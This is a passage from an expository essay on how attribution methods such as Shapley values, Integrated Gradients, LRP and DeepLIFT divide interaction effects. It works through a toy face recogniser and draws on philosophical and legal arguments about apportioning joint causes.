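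A group's interaction effect can contain several Taylor terms, and each region's share is then the sum of its shares of those terms. Suppose the last part of the recogniser's formula is 1.20 × eyes² × mouth − 0.80 × eyes × mouth. The masked scores are again unchanged. The eyes get 0.80 from the first term and −0.40 from the second, a total of 0.40. The mouth gets 0.40 from the first and −0.40 from the second, a total of zero.

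Terms can also cancel completely. If the last part is 0.40 × eyes² × mouth − 0.40 × eyes × mouth, the eyes and mouth have no interaction effect in the masked scores, but Integrated Gradients gives the eyes 0.067 and the mouth −0.067. A weighted sum of group effects cannot produce these numbers, because any weight multiplied by an interaction effect of zero is zero. Only the more detailed version of Deng and colleagues' result, with a weight for each Taylor term, still holds.

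Integrated Gradients does not itself need a Taylor series. For the ReLU expression 0.40 × max(0, eyes + mouth − 1), both derivatives are zero until the regions are half faded in and 0.40 after that, so the eyes and mouth get 0.20 each. The method fails for 0.40 × min(eyes, mouth) because the eyes and mouth are equal all along the path, and the minimum has no derivative where its two inputs are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note the same problem with the maximum of two inputs.

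Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients usually gives more of an interaction effect to pixels with larger values, such as white ones. Their formula supports this only in part. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the term x × y equally between x and y, however bright x is. Brightness matters when the function adds terms with different exponents. For x²y + xy² with x = 3 and y = 1, Integrated Gradients assigns x 7 of the output of 12. If both inputs were 1, they would get equal shares.

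Another of the fourteen methods, Expected Gradients, averages the results of Integrated Gradients over many randomly chosen baselines. For each baseline, the exponents determine the shares in the same way.

### Does Gradient × Input ignore interactions?

Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the derivative at the actual photograph:

Gradient × Input(i) = xᵢ × (∂f/∂xᵢ at x)

Deng and colleagues prove that this score consists of a single first-order independent effect. The score still includes the interaction between the eyes and mouth, because at the complete face the derivative with respect to the eyes is 0.40 × mouth, which is 0.40. The scores are 0.20 for the nose and 0.40 each for the eyes and mouth, the same as the leave-one-out effects.

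This is because the proof expands the function around the photograph, while the proofs for the Shapley value, the leave-one-out effect and Integrated Gradients expand it around the baseline. The same 0.40 counts as an independent effect in the first expansion and an interaction effect in the second.

We can compare Gradient × Input with the other methods by using a baseline of zero. Multiplying xᵢ by the derivative of a term gives the term times κᵢ, the exponent of xᵢ. The method therefore includes interaction effects, and it gives each variable in a group this full amount. Integrated Gradients uses the same exponents but divides each by their sum. When the eyes variable is squared, Gradient × Input gives it 0.80 and the scores add up to 1.40.

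| Method | Nose | Eyes | Mouth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing one region | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients, eyes squared | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input, eyes squared | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

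A more serious weakness of Gradient × Input is that it measures the slope at only one point. If we replace 0.20 × nose with 0.20 × (2 × nose − nose²), the nose still adds 0.20 when it is fully visible, but the curve levels off there, so its derivative is zero. Gradient × Input therefore gives the nose a score of zero, even though the nose interacts with no other region.

Grad-CAM applies a similar calculation inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a set of maps that record how strongly different parts of the image activate it. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average derivative, adds the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero. Deng and colleagues leave out the last step and describe the rest as a sum of first-order independent effects. But these are effects of activations within the network, and a single activation may already depend on the eyes and mouth together.

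Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Differences in how the methods weight interaction effects probably explain only part of this disagreement, since methods also differ in their baselines.

### Passing credit back through the layers

The other six methods start with the network's output and pass credit back one layer at a time. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products zᵢ and a constant s called the bias, and applies a function such as ReLU to the total. The methods differ in how they divide a unit's credit among its inputs.

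LRP-ε, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, gives input i the share

zᵢ / (Σ z + s ± ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the ReLU version of the recogniser, a unit computes max(0, eyes + mouth − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 0.40. On the complete face, the eyes and mouth each contribute 1 to the unit's sum and the bias is −1, so the total is 1. With ε close to zero, the eyes and mouth each get the whole 0.40. They match Gradient × Input, and Deng and colleagues rely on a proof that the two methods are equivalent in networks that use ReLU. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases. The bias in this example does not disturb the match, but it does prevent the credit from adding up. The eyes and mouth together get 0.80 from a unit that contributed only 0.40.

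DeepLIFT Rescale avoids this by comparing each product with its value at the baseline, z̃ᵢ. Input i gets the share

(zᵢ − z̃ᵢ) / Σ (z − z̃)

The bias is the same in both cases and cancels out. The eyes and mouth each raise the unit's sum by 1, so each gets 0.20. Deng and colleagues prove that, within a single layer, this rule gives the same result as Integrated Gradients and therefore also divides interaction effects by exponent.

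LRP-αβ separates the inputs with positive products from those with negative ones. It divides a fraction α of the credit among the positive inputs and a fraction β among the negative inputs, each in proportion to its product. Deep Taylor is the special case in which α is 1 and β is 0, so the positive inputs get everything. Both methods can credit a region with an interaction effect in which it plays no part. Consider a unit that computes

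max(0, 1.5 + 3 × nose − eyes − mouth)

The output is 1.5 for a blank photograph, 0.5 with only the eyes or only the mouth visible, and 0 with both, because ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The eyes and mouth therefore have an interaction effect of 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.5. The complete face gives 2.5, which is 1 more than the blank photograph. Deep Taylor assigns this whole increase to the nose, including the 0.5 from the interaction between the eyes and mouth. If α is 2 and β is −1, LRP-αβ assigns 2 to the nose and −0.5 each to the eyes and mouth.

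DeepLIFT RevealCancel also separates positive from negative inputs, but it calculates each set's contribution by averaging over two orders, positive inputs first and negative inputs first. It assigns the effect of an interaction within one set entirely to that set. If an interaction involves both sets, the method assigns half the effect to each set and divides that half among the inputs involved in proportion to their exponents.

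Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for each unit and passes the credit back in those proportions. Deng and colleagues' theorem gives it the same weights as the Shapley value, 1/|S|, but the proof covers only one layer at a time, and the result for a whole network can differ. Suppose a score rises by 0.60 only when the left eye, the right eye and the mouth are all visible. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.20. A network could compute this in two stages, with one unit that adds the two eyes and a later unit that combines their sum with the mouth:

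0.60 × max(0, (left eye + right eye) + mouth − 2)

At the later unit, neither the sum of the eyes nor the mouth has any effect alone, so Deep SHAP gives each 0.30. It then splits the eyes' share, giving each eye 0.15. If a single unit added all three inputs, the network would compute the same function, but Deep SHAP would give each input 0.20. The results for the DeepLIFT rules, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor also describe one layer and may not hold for the whole network.

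### Three principles for dividing the effects

Deng and colleagues also use their formula to evaluate the methods, and they propose three principles for doing so. An attribution method should have a low approximation error, meaning it accounts for almost all the terms in the Taylor expansion. It should not allocate an effect to unrelated inputs, so an independent effect belongs only to its own region and an interaction effect only to the members of its group. Finally, it should allocate each effect completely, so that the shares add up exactly to the effect.

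| Methods | Low approximation error | No credit to unrelated inputs | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient × Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | no | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out, Prediction Difference | yes | yes | no |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | yes | no | yes |
| Occlusion-patch | yes | no | no |

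Six methods satisfy all three principles and eight do not. (The project page for Deng, Zou and colleagues (2024), *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, the journal version, counts seven failures.)

The results for Gradient × Input depend on the point of expansion. With an expansion around the baseline, the method accounts for every term but counts an interaction effect more than once, so it would pass on approximation error and fail on complete allocation, the reverse of the published results. Even with an expansion around the photograph, the pass on complete allocation is generous, because Deng and colleagues define the principle to cover every Taylor term, and the method gives no region any share of the higher-order ones. LRP-αβ allocates effects completely only if α and β add up to 1.

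The principles allow any division of the 0.40 between the eyes and mouth, even one that gives the mouth nothing, as long as the shares add up to the total. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the principles, but they divide the 0.40 differently when the value for the eyes is squared. Deng and colleagues say that a method that satisfies the principles is not necessarily ideal.

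They also compared the principles with two existing measures of quality. The first, infidelity, is the average squared error when attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes when the image is disturbed. On two small networks trained on handwritten digits, methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity, but some of the others also did well. The second measure is the fraction of the pixels with the highest attribution scores that lie inside a box people drew around the object. On two larger image networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, the methods that satisfied all the principles did slightly better on average. This result is weak support for the principles, because a network may rely on the background, and an accurate explanation would then highlight pixels outside the box.

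### How far the experimental check reaches

The unification rests on proofs, and Deng and colleagues' test on handwritten digits checks the formulas for only seven of the methods. They measured the error as the size of the difference between the two lists of scores, divided by the size of the method's own list. For a three-layer network with sigmoid functions, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error |
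|---|---|
| Prediction Difference | 2.69% |
| Leave-one-out | 2.46% |
| Occlusion-patch, 2 × 2 pixels | 2.36% |
| Shapley value | 1.18% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.90% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82% |
| Gradient × Input | 0 |

The zero error for Gradient × Input is not evidence for the theory, because the formula tested is the method's definition. The three methods with the largest errors all assign the whole interaction effect to every pixel in a group, which is probably why omitting interactions among three or more pixels from the calculation affects them most.

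The researchers had to omit terms above second order because there were too many of them. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three. A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has more than 78 million pairs. The errors were small even without the omitted terms, which shows that first- and second-order terms were nearly sufficient for this network over the short distance between each image and its noisy baseline.

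The first- and second-order terms can be much less accurate when the inputs are far from the baseline. For the function e^(x+y), with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 0.1, the leave-one-out effect of x is 0.1162. These terms give 0.1150, an error of about 1 per cent. With both inputs at 1, the effect is 4.67 and the terms give only 2.50, an error of 46 per cent.

The check therefore provides little evidence about large face recognition networks with whole regions masked. This matters less for the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value, because their weights follow from adding and subtracting masked scores and hold for any network. The weights for Integrated Gradients depend on the Taylor terms, and an experiment of this size cannot establish how a large network's interaction effects divide among those terms. Deng and colleagues also left out the methods that pass credit back through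 the layers.

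## Is there a correct way to divide an interaction effect?

For the invented recogniser, the Shapley value gives the nose, eyes and mouth 0.20 each. Hiding the nose lowers the recogniser's confidence by 0.20, but hiding either the eyes or the mouth lowers it by 0.40. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would wrongly expect the same drop for all three.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, point out the same tie in the function X₁ + 2 × X₂ × X₃. When every input is 1 and every baseline value is 0, each input gets a Shapley value of 1, even though changing X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as changing X₁. They accept the equal scores as a measure of each input's contribution to the prediction, but not as a description of how the function behaves.

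Their remedy is to leave the interaction effect whole. Call the amount by which a set of regions raises the score on a blank photograph its gain. Two sets A and B interact if

gain(A and B) ≠ gain(A) + gain(B)

The method groups regions that interact and credits each group with its gain. The eyes and mouth form a group with a score of 0.40, and the nose's score stays at 0.20. Sivill and Flach prove that these scores are the ordinary Shapley values of a game in which each group is a single player.

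However, grouping can hide independent effects. In the study-room example, where the score is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, all three objects belong to one group with a score of 5, so the explanation no longer shows the book's independent effect of 3. If every region of a face interacts with some other region, the groups may merge until the whole prediction is attributed to a single group.

The search for groups can also go wrong. To save time, Sivill and Flach's algorithm tests one input against all the others together and, if it finds an interaction, repeats the test on smaller and smaller halves of that set. With an empty room as the baseline, the book interacts with the desk and lamp together but with neither alone, so the algorithm would detect an interaction at first but find none once it tested the desk and lamp separately.

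### The axioms behind equal shares

The main argument for equal shares is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the whole change in confidence.
- Dummy: a region that never changes the confidence gets zero.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount in every context get the same score.
- Linearity: if one table of masked scores is the sum of two others, each region's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

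Lloyd Shapley's original list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives it, has only three axioms because the first covers both completeness and dummy.

These axioms imply the tie. Linearity lets us treat 0.20 × nose and 0.40 × eyes × mouth as separate games. In the first, the eyes and mouth never change the score, so they get zero and the nose gets the whole 0.20. In the second, the nose gets zero, so the eyes and mouth share the 0.40, and by symmetry they get 0.20 each. The same reasoning works for any network, because its table of masked scores is always a sum of such pieces, one for each group's effect.

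Without symmetry, a rule could give the eyes 0.30 and the mouth 0.10, or give the eyes the whole effect. The argument for symmetry is that swapping the labels "eyes" and "mouth" leaves all eight scores in the table unchanged, so any reason to favour the eyes must come from outside the table.

Linearity is needed when the two regions add different amounts alone. Suppose the eyes add 0.06 and the mouth adds 0.02, while their interaction effect is still 0.40. Symmetry no longer applies to the table as a whole, but linearity lets us divide the interaction effect separately. The regions are still interchangeable in that effect, so each again gets 0.20 of it.

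Game theorists have also studied the proportional Shapley value, which divides joint effects in proportion to what each player achieves alone. It would give the eyes 0.30 of the interaction effect and the mouth 0.10. It satisfies the other three axioms but not linearity, and it is undefined for the original recogniser, where neither the eyes nor the mouth has any effect alone.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) gives a reason to reject the proportional rule. It derives the Shapley value by replacing the linearity and dummy axioms with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, a region's score must not fall if the region adds at least as much as before in every context. The proportional rule violates this condition. If the mouth's independent effect rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the eyes' share of the interaction effect falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the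 eyes add the same amount as before. If the eyes' score should depend only on what the eyes add, and symmetry and completeness also hold, the regions must share the interaction effect equally.

It is less clear whether the result answers a useful question. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. That suits someone who wants to know what a place in a game is worth before the other players have joined. But no coalition forms at random in a complete photograph, and the random order of appearance is only a device for calculation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, distinguish two justifications for these methods, their mathematical properties and their suitability for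 the purposes people want explanations to serve, and the axioms supply only the first.

### Bricks, mortar and joint causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to assign each of them a quantity of the result. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He considered it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water.

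In the recogniser, the nose resembles a bricklayer who works separately, and the eyes and mouth resemble the bricks and mortar.

Lewontin was criticising heritability research, which tried to avoid this problem by dividing the variation across a population instead of the height of one individual. He objected that the answer then depends on which genes and environments are common. Functional ANOVA's answer likewise depends on the collection of photographs it averages over. When the eyes and mouth are each visible in half the photographs, they contribute equally to the variance of the score. If the mouth is visible in 90 per cent of them, independently of the eyes, the eyes' own contribution is 0.0324 and the mouth's is 0.0036. The eyes then appear nine times as important, although the formula treats the two regions identically.

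Lewontin accepted dividing an outcome among its causes only when their effects add up. The nose meets this condition because it raises the confidence by 0.20 whatever else is visible, and so its effect is the same in any collection of photographs. For all other cases, he wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment, just as the recogniser's table of eight scores gives the confidence for every combination of visible features.

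In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) argues that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors, and so obscure how hard it is to identify the factors behind differences in a trait. This is less of a problem in a masking experiment, because the investigator directly controls which regions are visible.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks when such questions have answers. His first example is whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics provides an answer because Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, both in the same unit. Genes and environment have no common unit, so nobody can say in general whether switching to another breed of plant is a larger change than switching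 to another fertilizer.

*Comparing apples with oranges* discusses Sober's argument and suggests that such comparisons may be trivial rather than meaningless. A plant can't exist without both genes and an environment. Once one is present, adding the other makes the full difference, so neither can be the stronger cause.

This describes the eyes and mouth well. Masking shows that each adds the whole 0.40 once the other is visible. The only reason to halve these amounts is to make them add up to the correct total. Lewontin's objection therefore seems correct about the two shares of 0.20, but it does not apply to the 0.40 effect of the pair.

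### Division as a convention

A division can still be useful if nobody mistakes it for a discovery about causes. Courts regularly divide joint effects. Suppose a driver knocks down a pedestrian, and a doctor's error at the hospital then leads to an amputation. Someone has to pay, so the court must divide the damages even if joint effects have no shares.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, treat such a case as a cooperative game whose players are the people who caused the damage. They consider a judgment acceptable if no group of players can object to it, and they argue that Shapley's axioms agree with basic principles of tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In a preface to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Bruno Deffains explains that French law divides liability among people at fault according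 to the gravity of each fault and its causal role. If nobody was at fault, only the causal role counts, and if that gives no answer, the people liable pay equal shares.

We can apply a similar test of acceptability to the recogniser by requiring that every group of regions get at least the rise it produces alone. The nose must then get at least 0.20, and the eyes and mouth together at least 0.40. These minimums add up to the full 0.60, so the nose gets exactly 0.20. The eyes can get anything from 0 to 0.40, with the rest going to the mouth, so the test doesn't determine how to divide the interaction effect.

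Unlike two defendants, the eyes and mouth have no claim to equal treatment, so a convention for dividing their interaction effect has to be justified by its use. Equal shares work well for adding up credit over thousands of photographs without counting anything twice. They are a poor choice for predicting what happens when someone puts on sunglasses, where the relevant number is the leave-one-out effect of 0.40. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually asking which axioms one prefers.

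### What three numbers leave out

Whatever rule an investigator chooses, three scores cannot reproduce the recogniser's behaviour. We can measure the loss by looking for the best additive formula, one that gives each region a fixed amount whenever it is visible. If all eight versions of the photograph count equally and "best" means the smallest sum of squared errors, the formula is

0.20 × nose + 0.20 × eyes + 0.20 × mouth

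Its amounts match the Shapley values, but it starts from 0 instead of 0.10. The table compares it with the formula that adds the Shapley values to the true starting score:

| Visible regions | Actual score | Best additive fit | 0.10 plus Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| nose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| eyes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| mouth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| nose and eyes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
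| nose and mouth | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| nose, eyes and mouth | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The best fit is off by 0.10 on every score. The Shapley values match the scores for the blank and complete photographs, as completeness requires, but are off by 0.20 whenever exactly one of the eyes and mouth is visible.

No other additive formula can keep all its errors below 0.10. In any additive formula, the interaction effect of the eyes and mouth is zero, but the real effect is 0.40. Inclusion-exclusion calculates that effect from four scores, so the errors in those scores must make up the 0.40 difference, and at least one of them must be 0.10 or more.

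In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) developed a general measure of this loss. They also use the function x₁ + 2 × x₂ × x₃, and compare it with x₁ + x₂ + x₃. When all inputs are 1, both functions give 3 and all the Shapley values are 1, so we can't tell from the scores alone which function has an interaction.

To calculate their measure for the recogniser, we treat the eight versions of the photograph as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two versions that differ by one region. Four of the edges correspond to uncovering the eyes, which adds nothing along two of them and 0.40 along the other two. A region without interactions would add the same amount along all four of its edges.

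The method then looks for eight new corner scores that rise by these amounts along the eyes' edges and stay constant along all other edges. When the eyes interact with another region, no set of scores does this exactly, so the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the recogniser, the fitted scores don't depend on whether the nose is visible. They are 0 with the eyes and mouth hidden, 0.10 with the eyes visible and the mouth hidden, −0.10 with the mouth visible and the eyes hidden, and 0.20 with both visible.

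The fitted score rises by 0.20 from the blank corner to the complete one, which is the eyes' Shapley value. The remaining errors on the edges form the *Shapley residual*. In the fitted table, uncovering the eyes adds 0.10 without the mouth and 0.30 with it, instead of 0 and 0.40, so each of the eyes' edges has an error of 0.10. The fitted score also changes by 0.10 along each of the mouth's edges, where it should stay constant, so those edges have errors of 0.10 too.

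Kumar and colleagues summarise a residual by dividing its length (the square root of the sum of its squared errors) by the length of the list of actual rises, calculated the same way. The result is 0.5 for the eyes and 0 for the nose, whose rises are all the same. The eyes and mouth as a group also have a residual of zero because their separate residuals cancel, which shows that they interact only with each other.

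A Shapley value of zero can hide a large effect. In an example from the same paper, a university admits an applicant if g + d − 2 × g × d is positive, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is −1 or 1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man would score 2 and be admitted. If both variables average zero, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0, because each variable has an independent effect of 1 and the Shapley value adds half of the interaction effect of −2.

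Kumar and colleagues found similar cancellation in a small decision tree trained to use the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. For one light level at ten in the morning, light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. The Shapley value averages these to −0.04, which makes light look unimportant.

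The residual is a warning about a score and does not replace it. Kumar and colleagues' exact calculation needs every masked score, which limits it to about 20 to 30 inputs. They also left open whether the warning helps people make better decisions. The residual can also come from the data instead of the model. If the replacement values follow correlations in the data, even the additive function x₁ + 3 × x₂ has residuals, which grow in proportion to the correlation.

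### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer about a model from its attribution scores. Its main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. The theorem uses a weaker form of linearity than Shapley's. This form requires that, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

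The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature varies within a small interval around its current value. It assumes that the feature can take any value in and slightly beyond this interval, and that the baseline has some probability of falling outside it. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that depend only on that feature inside the interval, behave there in whatever way the investigator wants to test, and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

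Suppose someone uses an attribution score to test which of two behaviours a model has inside the interval. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the second behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report the second behaviour when the model has the first. Under these assumptions, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity over the model class add up to at most 1, which is the same total a coin flip gives.

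Suppose a network uses only the brightness of the eyes, and its confidence is 0.50 for the photograph and 0.30 for a black baseline. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two, so the eyes must score 0.20. This score doesn't depend on how the network behaves near the photograph. Making the eyes slightly brighter might raise the confidence in one such network and lower it in another, but the score would be 0.20 in both. If the confidence at the baseline were 0.70 instead, the score would be −0.20, even if the network behaved the same way near the photograph.

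This example contains no interaction, so the theorem does not concern how to divide interaction effects. It also does not cover regions that are fully visible or fully hidden, because they have no intermediate values. If such a region takes part in no interactions, its Shapley value equals how much the network's output drops when the region is hidden. The tie between the nose, eyes and mouth comes from an interaction, unlike the failure that Bilodeau and colleagues describe, which comes from the distance between the photograph and the baseline.

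The theorem limits what can be learned from the Shapley value's scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the Shapley value satisfies both completeness and linearity.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average cases. For functions of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and certain baselines, the attribution score and the local slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution scores could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The Shapley-based method SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments.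 Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image experiments used single pixels as features, so we can conclude little from them about whole regions such as the eyes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and testing the model directly to answer it. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too sharply, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about whole regions can take far fewer evaluations. An investigator needs only two scores to find out what the eyes contribute when the nose and mouth are visible.

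Another impossibility result, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof assumes several equally good models that use the features differently. The result therefore applies to explanations meant to hold across those models, whereas the tie in the recogniser occurs within a single model.

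### Unequal shares

An investigator with a reason to favour one region can use a *weighted Shapley value*. Each region gets a positive weight, and the members of a group share its effect in proportion to their weights:

weighted Shapley(i) = Σ [weight of i / total weight of S] × effect of S

The sum is over all groups S that contain region i, including i by itself. If the eyes have a weight of 3 and the mouth a weight of 1, the eyes get 0.30 and the mouth gets 0.10. The nose gets 0.20 whatever its weight, because it has no interaction effect to share.

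The weights must come from outside the table of scores. In tort law, they can represent the seriousness of each person's misconduct. Ferey and Dehez show that the weighted Shapley value corresponds to a two-step procedure in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. The procedure first divides the damage by causation, as far as possible, and then by responsibility.

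Misconduct can't be used to weight regions of a face. An investigator could weight them by area, but a large region is not necessarily an important one. The result also can't show whether the weights are right, because some choice of weights will produce any division of the 0.40 that gives both regions a share. Integrated Gradients instead bases its unequal shares on the network's output for partly faded photographs. These shares depend on the network, but they describe its response to images that may not matter to anyone.

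*Asymmetric Shapley values* average only over orders in which causes appear before their effects, so they require knowing which features influence which others. Sivill and Flach give the example of a model that computes X₁ + X₃, where X₂ causes X₃ and X₃ is always a copy of X₂. If the replacement values respect this dependence, revealing X₂ also reveals the value of X₃. Because X₂ comes first, it gets all the credit for the X₃ term, even though the model never uses X₂ directly.

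With a fixed baseline, the same restriction can have the opposite effect. If the eyes must appear before the mouth in the recogniser, the eyes add nothing and the mouth then adds 0.40, which is the whole interaction effect. Using asymmetric values to credit causes over their consequences therefore also requires replacement values that follow the causal structure.

Sivill and Flach note that the need to specify this structure limits the use of such methods. The regions of a face in a photograph have no obvious causal order. A surgical mask hides the nose and mouth together, but neither region causes the other to disappear. The eyes do not cause the mouth, and causal knowledge gives no reason to put either one first.

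## When one part of the face can replace another

In the invented recogniser, the eyes and mouth raise the confidence only together. The left and right eyes of a face may do the opposite, because they look so alike that a network could recognise the person from either one. Suppose a second invented recogniser has only these two regions and gives these scores:

| Visible regions | Confidence score |
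|---|---|
| neither eye | 0.10 |
| left eye | 0.50 |
| right eye | 0.50 |
| both eyes | 0.50 |

Each eye has an independent effect of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The interaction effect of the pair is

0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.10 = −0.40

The independent effects count the same 0.40 rise twice, and the negative interaction effect subtracts the duplicate: 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.50. In this example, the negative sign indicates redundancy.

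### Three scores for the same eye

Three of the methods described earlier give the two eyes very different scores. The eyes and mouth of the first recogniser are shown for comparison:

| Method | Left eye and right eye | Eyes and mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing one region | 0.40 each | 0 each |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0.40 each |
| Shapley value | 0.20 each | 0.20 each |

Hiding both eyes removes the whole rise of 0.40, but someone who saw only the leave-one-out effects would think that the network ignores the eyes. An eyepatch would not reduce the rise at all, although the scores from revealing one eye at a time would lead a reader to expect a drop of 0.40. Those scores also add up to 0.80, twice the actual rise.

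The Shapley values add up correctly, but a reader could take them to mean that an eyepatch would lower the network's output by 0.20. No change of that size occurs in the table, because uncovering an eye adds either 0.40 or nothing. The Shapley values also don't show whether parts of the face can replace each other, as the two eyes can, or need each other, as the eyes and mouth do. Reporting both the standalone effect and the in-context effect, the two measures that Oh distinguishes, does show the difference.

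A positive Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to discard unnecessary inputs. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds no information about the outcome, but it can still get a positive Shapley value because it is informative when X₃ is unknown. This redundancy comes from correlation in the data, whereas the redundancy between the two eyes comes from the function the network computes. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values can mix redundancy with synergy when inputs are correlated.

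An explanation can also report sets of regions instead of numbers. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a set of pixels as sufficient if the network's classification stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the classification. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. If a face counts as recognised at a confidence of 0.50, each eye is a sufficient set by itself in the second recogniser, and the only necessary set consists of both eyes. In the first recogniser, the eyes and mouth together are the only sufficient set, and each of them is a necessary set by itself.

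### How often image networks accept substitutes

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) searched for sufficient sets in 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence with the other patches blurred. Across thirteen networks, the average number of such sets per photograph ranged from 6.8 to 12.6, and the average set contained between five and nine patches.

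Many of these sets may share most of their patches, so the counts exaggerate how often one part of an image can fully replace another. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) applied a stricter test that let two sets share at most one patch. About 30 per cent of 5,000 ImageNet photographs still had more than one sufficient set.

If two sufficient sets share no patches, they usually have a negative interaction. Suppose the complete photograph gets a probability of 0.90. Each set alone then gets at least 0.81, while the two together can get at most 1. If we treat each set as one region, their interaction effect is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, plus the score of the fully blurred image, which should be small.

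Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small sets of patches, and compositional if it builds its confidence from many parts together. To compare networks, they removed patches from the sufficient sets and counted the subsets that kept at least half the confidence. Swin-T, a transformer, averaged 7,268 such subsets per photograph, and ResNet50, an older convolutional network, averaged 297. Removing some patches therefore tended to reduce ResNet50's confidence much more than Swin-T's. The number of sufficient sets separates the two types less clearly, because the two oldest convolutional networks had the fewest.

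These photographs show many kinds of objects and animals, so the figures do not apply directly to face recognition. However, a later section describes a face recognition network for which losing one eye rarely mattered.

### Counting gains or counting damage

Two regions form an AND pattern if an effect requires both of them, and an OR pattern if either is enough. Which pattern an investigator finds depends on whether they add regions to a blank face or remove them from a complete one. With the first recogniser, we can record the damage, meaning the fall from the full confidence of 0.70:

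| Hidden regions | Damage |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
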